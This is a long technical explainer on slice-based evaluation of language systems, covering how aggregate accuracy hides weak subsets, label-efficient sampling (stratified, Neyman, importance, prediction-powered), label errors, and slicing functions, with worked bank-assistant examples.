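# Slice-based evaluation of language systems: finding failures that overall accuracy hides

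## What is a slice, and how can a good average hide a bad one?

Slice-based evaluation tests a machine learning system separately on chosen subsets of its inputs, called slices, such as questions about one topic or sentences that contain a negation. More commonly, engineers test the system on all its inputs together and report one score. Both methods apply to many language systems, including those that route customer messages, judge whether a review is favourable, or answer questions. Engineers measure slices because a system can handle nearly all inputs correctly and still fail on most inputs of one kind, with little effect on the overall score.

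### Basic terms

The core of such a system is a model, a program that has learned its behaviour from examples instead of following written rules. To find out how well it works, developers keep some examples, called the test set, out of training. Each one pairs an input with a label, the answer the developers treat as correct. For a bank's message-sorting system, an input might be "my new card still hasn't come" and its label *card delivery*. The developers run the model on every input in the test set and compare its predictions with the labels. The fraction that match is the accuracy, and the fraction that don't is the error rate. A single score like this for the whole test set is called an aggregate metric.

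A slice is a subset of the inputs that share a stated property. For example, all messages about lost cards form a slice, as do all messages containing the word "not", and one message can belong to both. The slice share, w, is the fraction of all inputs that belong to the slice. The slice error rate, e, is the fraction of inputs in the slice that the model gets wrong. A slice is weak if its error rate is well above that of the other inputs. Developers define which inputs belong to a slice by writing a slicing function, a rule or small program that can be as simple as a search for a word.

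The definition of a slice varies slightly between papers. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) defines a slice by conditions on recorded features, such as country = Germany and gender = male, and calls the rest of the data its counterpart. *Slice-based Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) uses the word only for subsets that are critical to an application. The first, broader definition is more convenient for evaluation because developers often want to measure a subset before they know whether it is critical.

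### The arithmetic of an average

Every input lies either inside a given slice or outside it. The overall error rate is therefore an average of two error rates, each weighted by its share of the inputs:

overall error = w · e(slice) + (1 − w) · e(rest)

The same identity holds for any score that averages over individual inputs. Chung and colleagues give the example of a model that uses census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They score it by log loss, a penalty that grows as the model's stated probability moves away from the truth. The loss averages 0.41 over 20,000 men and 0.22 over 10,000 women, which gives the 0.35 they report for everyone. It averages 0.56 over the roughly 400 people with doctorates.

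Now suppose that 2% of the queries to a bank's assistant concern lost cards. The current model gets 40% of these wrong, against 3% of all other queries. Its overall error is 0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.0374, so its accuracy is 96.26%. The developers then train a new model, which errs on 60% of the lost-card queries and 2.5% of the rest. Its accuracy is 96.35%. In a run of 100,000 queries the counts look like this:

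| | Queries | Errors, current model | Errors, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost cards | 2,000 | 800 (40%) | 1,200 (60%) |
| Everything else | 98,000 | 2,940 (3%) | 2,450 (2.5%) |
| All | 100,000 | 3,740 (3.74%) | 3,650 (3.65%) |

A team that compares only the bottom row will replace the current model with the new one, and customers with lost cards will get 400 more wrong answers. Overall accuracy still rises because the weight outside the slice is 49 times the weight inside it (0.98 to 0.02), so an improvement of one percentage point outside offsets a deterioration of 49 points inside. Here the improvement was half a point, so the error rate on lost cards could have climbed to 64.5% before overall accuracy fell.

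An aggregate metric also only loosely limits the error rate within a slice. Since the error rate elsewhere cannot be negative, the slice's error rate can be no higher than the overall error rate divided by w, the slice's share of queries. With an overall error rate of 3.74%, a slice with 10% of the queries can have an error rate of up to 37.4%. For a slice with 2% of the queries, the formula gives 187%, so even a 100% error rate is possible. An overall accuracy of 96.26% is therefore compatible with a model that gets every lost-card query wrong and about 1.8% of the others.

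Chen and colleagues produced the pattern with an actual, if very small, neural network and artificial data. A straight line separated the two classes for over 95% of the points, and along that line the researchers placed two small regions that broke the rule. The network learned the line and little else. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale that here runs to 100, was 96.56 overall, 52.94 in one region and 68.75 in the other. (F1 is not an average over single inputs, so the identity does not apply to it exactly.)

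### Why a small slice can matter

The new model in the example makes 90 fewer mistakes in every 100,000 queries, so it is the better choice if all mistakes do equal harm. But it makes 400 more errors on lost cards and 490 fewer elsewhere, so it is the worse choice if an error on a lost card does more than 1.225 times the harm of an error elsewhere. Someone whose stolen card stays active because the assistant misread the message has probably lost more than someone who had to ask twice about opening hours. The difference in harm is far larger in other applications, such as Chen and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that fails to detect cyclists at night.

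Rare queries can also be commercially important. In *Overton*, which describes a system used in production at Apple, Ré, Niu and colleagues (2019) point out that 0.1% of queries may correspond to a feature that appears in an advertisement. If the model failed on all of those queries, overall accuracy would drop by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Some slices matter because laws or regulators call for results on them. The EU's AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state, "when appropriate", how the system performs on the specific persons or groups it is meant for (European Commission, *Article 13*). The EU has postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside other products (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). For medical software, *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating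 artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* lists evaluation on subsets as an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration.

New York City's rules for hiring software are more detailed. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) requires employers to have a yearly audit that compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The auditor computes how often members of each group advance or score above the median, not how often the tool is wrong about them. The auditor may leave a category with less than 2% of the data out of the comparison, but must justify the omission and still report the group's size and rate.

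### Test data with the same gaps as the training data

The calculations so far assume that the test set contains the slice in its true proportion, but often it does not. Developers usually collect one body of data and split it into training and test sets. If hardly anyone in that data wrote about a lost card, the model had little chance to learn the subject, and the test set has few inputs that could expose the failure. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *Beyond Accuracy* that held-out data contains the same biases as the training data, so scores on it may overestimate real-world performance.

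If the test set has no lost-card queries, w is zero there but not in use, and the slice drops out of the sum. The current model then scores 97% and the new model 97.5%, and even a careful breakdown by topic would miss the failures because there are no such queries to examine. Their share of queries can also change after release. The new model has the higher accuracy when lost cards make up 2% of queries, the two are level at about 2.4%, and the current model leads by 93.3% to 91.75% at 10%. The ranking of models by aggregate accuracy therefore depends on the mix of inputs.

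### Hidden stratification

The slices in these examples have names, and someone could have looked them up, but some subsets have never been recorded. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, use "hidden stratification" for data with unrecognised subsets that may affect a model's training, its measured performance and patient outcomes. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several visually distinct kinds of tumour, and evaluators can't score them separately if the test set has only that label.

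Their best-known example concerns pneumothorax, air that has escaped into the space around a lung. The model came from other researchers and reproduced a well-known result on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether they had a drain, and about 80% did. The researchers scored the model by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The model did worse on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

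The same paper examines a hip-fracture model with an overall AUC of 0.994. The model found 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 that the radiologist classed as subtle. By the identity above, it missed about 1.4% of the other 605, so it missed subtle fractures roughly seven times as often. The researchers report that the shortfall on subtle fractures is statistically significant, though it rests on about four missed fractures. In a test with more data, they trained a model on 20 broad classes of everyday photographs and scored it on the five subclasses within each. The worst subclass could score more than 30 points below its class. When the researchers shuffled the subclass labels at random, the variance between subclasses shrank by 66% on average, so chance does not account for most of the spread.

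Not every model suffers from hidden stratification. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), including Oakden-Rayner, tested a commercial chest X-ray system trained to recognise 124 separate findings. On 2,557 studies, its AUC for ordinary pneumothorax was 0.981, and it did no worse, within a margin of 0.05, on cases without a drain. The researchers credit the detailed training labels, which is plausible, but they did not test a version with coarser labels. The test images also came from the same population as the training images, and the lead author's contact address was at the company that sells the system. The largest drop, still within the margin, was for patients who were not upright, the only subgroup examined that was missing from the 124 findings. The general problem remains. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes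 in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes slicing by recorded attributes as still the standard approach in medicine, but unable to detect failures tied to attributes the records leave out.

### Measuring, constructing and searching

Work on slices consists of three activities that are easy to confuse because each produces a list of things a model does badly. But they start from different knowledge, and their numbers mean different things.

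Developers can *measure* a slice only after someone has defined it. They apply a slicing function to real inputs, label the ones it selects, and compute the error rate. This gives an estimate of e, which they can use with w in the identity. The main obstacle is cost, since a random sample must be large to contain many examples of a rare slice.

*Constructing* tests means writing new inputs that exercise a chosen behaviour, which is useful when the existing data has few or no examples of it. Ribeiro and colleagues filled in sentence patterns to produce many negated statements, such as "I didn't love the food", and a commercial sentiment model failed on 76.4% of them. The model handled simple negation badly, but this figure doesn't provide any information about w. It would also be a mistake to use it as e in the identity, because the researchers composed the sentences and the model may misread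 the negated sentences that customers write at a different rate.

*Searching* is a way to find weak slices that nobody has thought of. Chung and colleagues observe that practitioners may not know all the important slices in advance, even after long study of the data. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) similarly argue in *BEHAVIORBOX* that breaking down a current language model's results into predetermined categories works only if someone knows the relevant categories and the data records them. A search therefore starts from the model's results and looks for a property that the failures share. The radiologist who noticed the missing chest drains did this by eye, while algorithms group similar inputs or try many combinations of recorded features. With enough combinations, some will have a high error rate by chance, so developers still have to measure the error rate of each candidate slice on inputs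 that the search did not use.

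## How many labels does it take to see a rare failure, and how can fewer do?

People have to label a sample of inputs before developers can measure a slice's error rate. Labeling is usually the expensive part of an evaluation, because a model can process far more queries than people can read.

### The cost of a random sample

If a slice makes up a fraction w of inputs, a random sample of n inputs contains about n · w members of the slice, so finding m of them takes about m/w labels. For a slice that makes up 0.1% of queries, finding 100 examples takes about 100,000 labels.

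Finding a single failure takes fewer. A random input is a failure from the slice with probability w · e, so the chance that n inputs include no such failure is (1 − w · e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − w · e) ≈ 3 / (w · e)

because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − x) is close to −x when x is small. With w = 0.1% and e = 30%, the answer is about 10,000 labels. On average they include ten slice members, three of them failures. The developers would learn that the model can fail on such queries, but very little about how often it does. The table shows both costs for slices with an error rate of 30%.

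| Slice share | Labels for a 95% chance of one failure | Labels for 100 slice examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2% | 500 | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

Even 100 slice examples give only a rough estimate. The standard error, the typical distance between an estimated rate and the true one, is √(e(1 − e)/m). Here that is √(0.3 × 0.7/100), or 4.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side, so the estimate is 30% plus or minus 9 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many slice examples, which requires 400,000 random labels. This calculation holds only if the developers chose the slice in advance, because if they test many slices, some will look weak by chance.

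Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, derive the same dependence on rarity for standard performance measures. The number of random labels needed to estimate overall accuracy depends only on the accuracy and the desired precision of the estimate. For recall, the fraction of truly positive cases that a classifier finds, the number is also divided by the frequency of positive cases. Recall is accuracy on the slice of positive cases, so the m/w rule applies. If positives occur once in a million inputs, annotators will label a million inputs on average to find one.

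Developers need this many labels when a person has to read each input to tell whether it belongs to the slice. If a slicing function can identify members from the text alone, developers can run it over 100,000 unlabelled queries and label only the 100 or so it selects. This saves more labelling than any statistical method discussed below. But a search for "lost card" will miss the customer who writes "I think I left it on the train", and the model may do worse on such messages than on the ones the search finds. Invariance tests need no labels, because they check only that a harmless edit leaves the prediction unchanged.

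### Wrong labels among rare errors

The arithmetic so far treats every label as correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged examples to whose labels a trained model gave a low probability. The researchers had five crowd workers review each flagged example, or each of a sample in the two largest sets, and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. They estimated that on average at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. For the three text sets, the estimates were 1.1% for newsgroup posts, 2.9% for film reviews and 3.9% for product reviews.

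These are lower bounds because the workers saw only flagged examples. When experts also reviewed unflagged images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they judged 16% of them to have a wrong or incomplete label. That would put ImageNet's total closer to 20% than to the 6% in the main count.

A wrong label usually makes a correct prediction look like an error. Suppose a fraction ν of labels is wrong, independently of the model's mistakes, and that a wrong label almost never happens to match a wrong prediction. Then

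measured error ≈ e + ν(1 − e)

With ν = 3.3%, a true error rate of 40% appears as 42%, which makes little practical difference. But a true rate of 3% appears as 6.2%, and a true rate of 0.5% appears as 3.8%. In the last case, about 87% of the apparent errors are annotator mistakes. The problem is worse when searching a random sample for rare failures. The 10,000 labels expected to reveal about three failures in the 0.1% slice would also include about 330 wrong labels.

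Language models now make so few errors on some older tests that mistakes in the tests themselves have become a practical problem. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes a manual clean-up of benchmarks that current models had nearly mastered. On most of them, wrong labels and faulty questions accounted for more than half of the apparent errors, and on one they accounted for 93%. On another, the clean-up reduced the average number of errors from 56.2 to 9.9.

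Label errors can also distort comparisons between slices and between models, because they are rarely spread evenly. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) cites a dataset in which 23.7% of labels were wrong and attributes the errors to its annotation guidelines. If guidelines mishandle one kind of sentence, every accurate model will look weak on that slice, and more labels made under the same guidelines won't help. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) re-scored unchanged predictions of which meaning a word has in its sentence, using 4,861 items. The final round of label corrections raised the scores of language models by 1.7 to 3.8 points and those of older, specially trained systems by only 0.3 to 0.7, so the uncorrected labels had understated the language models' lead.

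A second person can recheck the inputs on which the model and the label disagree, a precaution that takes little work. At a measured error rate of 6%, it adds about 60 readings per 1,000 labels. It will miss wrong labels that the model agrees with because it has learned the annotators' mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues' results suggest that this happens. Among 34 image models, the one that best matched the original labels on mislabelled images ranked 29th once the researchers corrected those labels.

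### Stratified sampling

If developers know something about each input before anyone labels it, they can choose which inputs to label more efficiently. In stratified sampling, they first divide the inputs into groups, called strata, that don't overlap. They decide how many labels each stratum will get, draw that many inputs from it at random, and measure its error rate. Finally, they multiply each stratum's error rate by its share of all inputs and add up the results:

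estimated overall error = Σ w(h) · e(h)

where h runs over the strata and e(h) is the rate measured in the sample. This is the identity for the average of slices, applied to estimates. Two overlapping slices, such as lost-card messages and messages containing "not", have to become four strata: both, neither, and each one alone.

The variance of the estimate, the square of its standard error, is

variance = Σ w(h)² · σ(h)² / n(h)

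Here n(h) is the number of labels in stratum h and σ(h) = √(e(h)(1 − e(h))) is the spread of outcomes within it. The spread is greatest when the model gets half the inputs wrong. It is zero when the model gets all of them right or all of them wrong, and then a single label would reveal the stratum's error rate.

Proportional allocation gives each stratum a share of the labels equal to its share of the inputs, so n(h) = n · w(h). The sample then has the right mix of inputs by design, whereas a random sample has it only on average. Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, show that this lowers the variance by (1/n) · Σ w(h)(e(h) − e)², where e is the overall error rate. The reduction is large if error rates differ greatly between strata and zero if they are equal.

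Neyman allocation, which takes its name from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, also accounts for the spread within each stratum:

n(h) = n · w(h)σ(h) / Σ w(j)σ(j)

Neyman allocation gives the overall estimate a variance of (Σ w(h)σ(h))²/n, the smallest of any way to divide n labels. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* that if the strata are large and the developers know every σ(h), Neyman allocation is at least as precise as proportional allocation, which is at least as precise as random sampling.

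The strata can be slices, or they can be based on the model's confidence, which requires no idea of what the inputs have in common. Kumar and Raj grouped about 700,000 news texts by a classifier's confidence in its predictions, then counted the labels needed to estimate its accuracy with an average error of one percentage point. Random sampling needed 284 labels, proportional allocation 218 and an equal split between the strata 118. Neyman allocation, with the spreads estimated from a first batch of labels, did only slightly better than the equal split. On a smaller set of newsgroup posts, proportional allocation needed about 16% fewer labels than random sampling, the equal split 22% fewer and Neyman allocation 27% fewer.

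Fogliato and colleagues found an even wider range when they evaluated an image classifier using ten strata. Stratified sampling was about ten times as efficient as random sampling on some tasks and no better on others. The gain in efficiency depends on how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Dividing 1,000 labels

The purpose of the measurement matters, as the example of the bank's assistant shows. As before, lost-card queries make up 2% of all queries, and the assistant gets 40% of them wrong, compared with 3% of other queries. Suppose a slicing function can recognise lost-card queries and the developers have a budget of 1,000 labels.

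The spread is √(0.4 × 0.6) = 0.490 inside the slice and √(0.03 × 0.97) = 0.171 outside it. Multiplying each spread by its group's share gives 0.0098 for the slice and 0.1672 for the rest. Neyman allocation therefore assigns 0.0098/0.1770, or 5.5%, of the labels to the slice. The table compares the standard errors of this plan and others, in percentage points.

| Plan | Labels in slice | Labels elsewhere | Standard error, slice | Standard error, overall |
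|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 20 | about 980 | 11.0 | 0.600 |
| Proportional | 20 | 980 | 11.0 | 0.577 |
| Neyman | 55 | 945 | 6.6 | 0.560 |
| One fifth to the slice | 200 | 800 | 3.5 | 0.595 |
| Equal split | 500 | 500 | 2.2 | 0.749 |

Neyman allocation is the best plan for estimating the overall error rate, though the gain is modest. A random sample would need about 1,150 labels to match it. Neyman allocation still estimates the slice's error rate poorly, with a 95% interval from about 27% to 53%. The slice gets few labels because its share is squared in the variance of the overall estimate.

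The equal split measures the slice three times as precisely as Neyman allocation does. A random sample would need 25,000 labels to contain as many lost-card queries as the equal split does. But the equal split's overall estimate is less precise than one from a random sample of 650 labels. Equal allocation worked well on Kumar and Raj's news texts because it comes close to the best plan when w(h)σ(h) is similar in every stratum. Here that product is 17 times as large outside the slice as inside. On another of their datasets, equal allocation did worse than random sampling under most ways of forming the strata.

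One compromise is to put 200 labels in the slice, which cuts its standard error from 11.0 points to 3.5 and still leaves the overall estimate slightly more precise than under random sampling. If the developers mainly want to know how much worse the model does on lost cards than elsewhere, the best division depends only on the spreads, not the shares, with 742 labels in the slice and 258 outside.

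Whichever sampling plan they use, the developers have to weight each slice by its true share when they combine the results. A plain average over the equal split would put the overall error rate at 21.5%, when it is actually 3.74%.

### Importance sampling

Stratified sampling treats all inputs in a group alike. Importance sampling instead gives each input its own probability of selection, so that annotators see more of the inputs that look likely to be informative. The procedure corrects for the uneven selection by weighting each result. If an input's chance of selection on a given draw is q when it would be p under random sampling, its result counts p/q times:

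estimated error = (1/n) · Σ (p/q) · z

where z is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer.

For example, suppose the developers set the probabilities so that lost-card queries make up 20% of the draws instead of 2%. Each lost-card query gets a weight of 0.02/0.20 = 0.1, and every other query gets a weight of 0.98/0.80 = 1.225. In 1,000 draws, they can expect 80 errors on lost-card queries and 24 on other queries. The weighted total is 80 × 0.1 + 24 × 1.225 = 37.4, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct overall error rate of 3.74%. The weights make the estimate right on average for any choice of q, as long as every input that the model might get wrong has some chance of being selected.

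The choice of q affects only the precision. Marchant and Rubinstein derive the best q for a range of measures. For an error rate, q should be proportional to p times the square root of the chance that the model is wrong on that input. If two inputs have the same p, one with a 36% chance of error should be drawn six times as often as one with a 1% chance. Those chances are unknown at the start, so their method first estimates them from the classifier's scores, then labels a batch, updates the estimates and uses them to draw the next batch.

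They tested it on seven datasets, mainly to estimate F1 scores. In one, the task was to decide whether two records described the same product, and there were about 1,075 non-matching pairs for each match. The mean squared error (MSE), the average squared distance from the true value, was at least ten times as high with random or proportional stratified sampling as with the importance-sampling methods. Since MSE is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, random sampling would have needed about ten times as many labels to match their accuracy. Random sampling was competitive when the classes were closer in size. Importance sampling saves the most labels when the measure depends on a rare group and the scores help to identify it.

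Yilmaz, Hayes and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation*, point out that importance sampling can select the same input twice and cannot guarantee to select any particular one. They propose Poisson sampling, which decides separately for each input whether to include it. It can include an input with probability 1 if that input could greatly affect the result. The expected error is lower than with importance sampling, but developers don't know in advance exactly how many labels they will need.

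### Correcting automatic scores with human labels

Stratified and importance sampling use predictions to decide which inputs people should label. Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, uses predictions in the estimate as well. An automatic judge, often another language model, scores every answer, and people label a small random sample. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimator in a compact form:

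estimate = λ · (average judge score on the unlabelled answers) + average over the labelled answers of (human label − λ · judge score)

With λ = 1, the estimate is the judge's average plus the average gap between people and the judge. Suppose a judge marks 8% of 10,000 unlabelled answers as wrong. In a sample of 300 others, people mark 11% as wrong and the judge marks 9%. The judge is too lenient by two points, so the estimate is 8% + 2% = 10%. This is lower than the 11% from human labels alone because the judge's scores indicate the sample contained slightly more bad answers than usual.

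The weight λ determines how much the estimate relies on the judge, and λ = 0 leaves only the human labels. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the judge is biased. With a very large set of unlabelled answers, the best λ is the slope of the line that predicts human labels from judge scores. The variance is then 1 − ρ² times the variance from human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between human labels and judge scores. A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the number of human labels needed.

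Judges are often less accurate than that. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with the human preference in 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbot answers. If the two outcomes were equally common and the judge made both kinds of mistake equally often, the correlation would be about 0.37 and the saving only 13%.

A correction that is right on average across all queries can also be badly wrong for a slice. Suppose a judge detects only half of the assistant's errors on lost cards, so it marks 20% of those answers wrong when 40% are, but is accurate on everything else. Across all queries, it underestimates the error rate by only 0.4 points. Adding that to its score for the slice gives 20.4%, about half the true rate. To find the right correction, the developers need human labels from the slice itself. If they have 20, and the judge's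 labels have a correlation of 0.7 with them, the standard error for the slice falls from 11.0 points to 7.8, about what 39 human labels would give without a judge.

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, therefore estimate a separate correction and a separate λ for each stratum. They also adapt Neyman allocation, assigning more labels to strata where the gap between human ratings and the judge's ratings varies most. In one test, they divided machine-written summaries into ten strata by the judge's score and estimated how many were fully supported by the source document. With 300 human ratings, their method gave an interval about as narrow as 600 ratings would have given without a judge. In simulations where the judge was equally good in every stratum, stratifying did not help.

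The confidence intervals are valid only for large samples, and their validity also depends on how people choose which answers to label. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on prediction-powered evaluation assumes a sampling scheme fixed in advance. If evaluators use earlier labels to choose which answers to label next, they need a method designed for adaptive sampling.

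### Separating sampling gains from estimation gains

The same scores can guide both the choice of inputs to label and the final estimate, so the savings reported for each use may overlap. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured the two separately. They used three datasets of human preferences between answers, and 19 question-answering systems with 1,000 human-judged answers each. All the human labels already existed, so they hid them, revealed only those that a method requested, and compared the resulting estimate with the true average. They repeated this thousands of times, and in the main tests a method could request up to a quarter of the labels.

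On the preference data, sampling in proportion from ten score bins reduced the MSE by 7% to 38% compared with no binning. Correcting the estimate without binning reduced the MSE by 5% to 38%. But after binning, even the best possible linear correction, calculated using every human label, removed only another 1.0% to 3.5% on the preference data and 1.5% to 5.3% for the question-answering systems. Corrections estimated from the sample itself brought no further improvement on the preference data, because the error in estimating them cancelled the small gain available. Shuffling the scores at random before binning eliminated the benefit of binning.

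This helps explain why published savings are hard to compare. A method can look impressive compared with a plain random sample but add almost nothing to a stratified one. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a proportional sample from five to ten score bins, or fewer if the labeling budget is small. Their advice is for estimating an overall average. For a rare slice, developers would first have to set aside enough labels for it, and could then apply the same binning within it.

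They also found that a more precise average does not always lead to a better decision. A version of Neyman allocation gave more precise estimates than proportional sampling for 13 of the 19 systems, but the chance of correctly identifying the best system fell from 99.1% to 97.2%. Identifying the best system depends on the differences between a few leading systems, just as a decision about lost cards depends on one slice.

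### When the guess about errors is wrong

Every design that needs fewer labels than random sampling requires some idea of where the errors are. Stratified sampling needs strata with different error rates, Neyman allocation needs the spread within each stratum, importance sampling needs a chance of error for each input, and prediction-powered inference needs a judge that agrees somewhat with people. If this information is merely useless, it does little harm. Proportional sampling from meaningless strata performs about as well as random sampling, and a well-chosen λ falls towards zero when the judge doesn't help.

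Confident mistakes are dangerous because they lead developers to withhold labels where they need them most. Suppose the assistant's confidence scores suggest an error rate of 0.2% on lost cards when the true rate is 40%. Neyman allocation would then assign the slice 5 labels out of 1,000. The standard error for the slice would be 22 points, and the overall standard error would rise to 0.69 points, worse than with a random sample. In about 8% of such evaluations, all five labeled answers would be correct, and the slice would appear to have no errors.

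Liu and colleagues observed this when they allocated labels according to the scores' apparent uncertainty. The change in MSE for the question-answering systems ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. The largest reduction came from a system whose five lowest-scoring bins contained no variation, so labels were more useful in other bins. In the system with the largest increase, the scores in the top bin were close to 1, so the formula cut that bin's labels from 25 to 5, but people accepted only 77% of the bin's answers.

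One remedy is to estimate the spreads from a pilot sample, but Kumar and Raj point out that a small pilot gives unreliable estimates, while a large one uses up the budget before the better allocation can begin. With ten pilot labels from the queries that don't concern lost cards, the chance of seeing no error is 0.97¹⁰, or 74%. If that happened, the estimated spread would be zero, and the formula would assign no further labels to 98% of the traffic. Kumar and Raj reduce the problem by allocating the remaining labels in small steps and updating the estimates after each, which lowered the variance by a further 5% to 18%.

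Liu and colleagues had mixed results with pilots. Their first pilot-based rule did worse than allocation by scores alone for all 19 question-answering systems. Averaging the two allocations beat the scores alone for 17 of the 19, but in only one of eight tests on preference data. The pilot also made the confidence intervals unreliable. With the averaged allocation, 95% intervals contained the true value in only 88% to 94% of repetitions. One reason is that the pilot results affected how many more labels each stratum received, and so how much the pilot counted in the final average.

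A simpler approach is to trust the scores less. Yilmaz and colleagues take a weighted average of the model's probability and 50%, giving the model's probability a weight of 0.9. A prediction with 99.9% confidence then counts as 94.9% certain, so its assumed chance of error rises from 0.1% to 5.1%. Liu and colleagues found that making the scores more extreme increased the MSE in 26 of 27 cases, while making them more moderate reduced it in 20.

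Developers can also choose part of the sample purely at random, an option Marchant and Rubinstein describe for labels that may later serve another purpose. If a fifth of the draws are random, every input keeps at least a fifth of its ordinary chance of selection, and no weight exceeds 5. This limits how far selection can neglect slices that nobody has named, which may lie among the inputs the model is most confident about. Finding those slices can still take many labels. If selection falls to that minimum for the 0.1% slice with a 30% error rate, a 95% chance of seeing one failure takes about 50,000 labels instead of 10,000. Choosing which inputs to label to discover such a slice is called active slice discovery, and it is a different task from estimating an error rate.

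## How do people define slices by intent, domain or linguistic feature?

A slicing function can assign inputs to a slice based on a field stored with each input, the words of the text, the output of another model, or a list compiled by hand. These methods differ in how much work they take and how often they put an input in the wrong slice.

### Where slice membership comes from

Stored fields are the easiest to use. A customer message may come with a date, a language and the app that sent it, and annotators may have added its intent, meaning what the customer wants to do. A rule on the text can count words, look for a negation, or call standard software that finds named entities such as people and places. If neither a field nor a rule captures the property, developers can ask a language model about each input. Here is one slicing function of each kind, in pseudocode:

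```
is_card_delivery(record):
    return record.true_intent == "card delivery"

has_negation(record):
    words = split_into_words(lowercase(record.text))
    return any word is "not", "no" or "never", or ends in "n't"

is_about_lost_card(record):
    answer = ask_language_model(
        "Is this customer reporting a lost card? Answer yes or no.",
        record.text)
    return answer == "yes"
```

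The negation rule selects "I can't log in" but misses "I cant log in" and "I hardly ever get a reply". Small programming choices also affect which inputs a rule selects. Chen and colleagues printed functions for slicing a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The function for the word "or" searches for those two letters anywhere, so it also selects sentences with "for" or "more". A negation function compares single characters with a list of whole words, so as printed it would select nothing. The researchers report results for that slice, so they presumably ran different code. Reading a few dozen selected and rejected inputs is usually enough to catch such mistakes.

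Developers mostly use whatever information is already available. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) examined the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a site for sharing model evaluations. The frequencies they list for 17 slicing criteria total 282: 124 for existing annotations such as domain or language, 109 for simple calculations such as text length, 46 for text patterns, and 3 for a topic model. The researchers also judged that 32 of the 41 tests in CheckList, which uses specially constructed inputs, would be hard to turn into rules for selecting existing text.

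A keyword search can miss most of the inputs that belong in a slice. In a set of hotel reviews, the keyword "location" found only 5.9% of the reviews about a hotel's location. Researchers then read 30% of the reviews in the slice and added terms such as "walk" and "far from", which raised the figure to 65%. Their alternative, SemSlicer, turns a criterion into a yes-or-no question. In its best fully automatic version, GPT-4 answers the question for eight sample inputs, and a smaller model uses these as examples when it answers for the whole dataset. They estimate that tagging 6,000 online comments for one slice costs about $1.70 with SemSlicer, compared with $432 for crowd workers.

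Across 26 slices with known members, SemSlicer's average F1 score for membership was 71.6%, or 75.9% when a researcher helped write the question. It scored 94.3% on hotel reviews about price but only 29.8% on comments that mention men. Newer taggers also make mistakes. In *PROBE* (2026), a language model that checked every row of a dataset for rare matches averaged an F1 of 79.7% on queries over multimodal data.

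People can also pick the examples in a slice by hand and save them as a curated set. This works for properties that are hard to put into words, and the set can be reused for every new model. But like constructed tests, a curated set doesn't show what share of the data belongs to the slice, and its error rate may not be typical of the slice.

### True intent and predicted intent

An intent can be a label assigned by people or a prediction by the model under test. Slicing by the prediction can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 100 customers ask a streaming service's assistant to cancel their subscription, and it misclassifies 40 of the requests as billing questions. It also receives 900 real billing questions and classifies them all correctly. Accuracy on cancellation requests is 60% when slices are based on people's labels, but 100% when they are based on predictions, because the 40 errors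 move to the billing slice, where accuracy is still about 96%.

| Slice | Messages | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True intent: cancel | 100 | 40 | 60% |
| Predicted intent: cancel | 60 | 0 | 100% |
| True intent: billing | 900 | 0 | 100% |
| Predicted intent: billing | 940 | 40 | 95.7% |

The predicted-cancel slice looks perfect because it contains none of the misread requests. The 40 errors are in the predicted-billing slice, where they are diluted by 900 correct answers. A team that saw only the predicted slices might try to improve billing, which has no problem.

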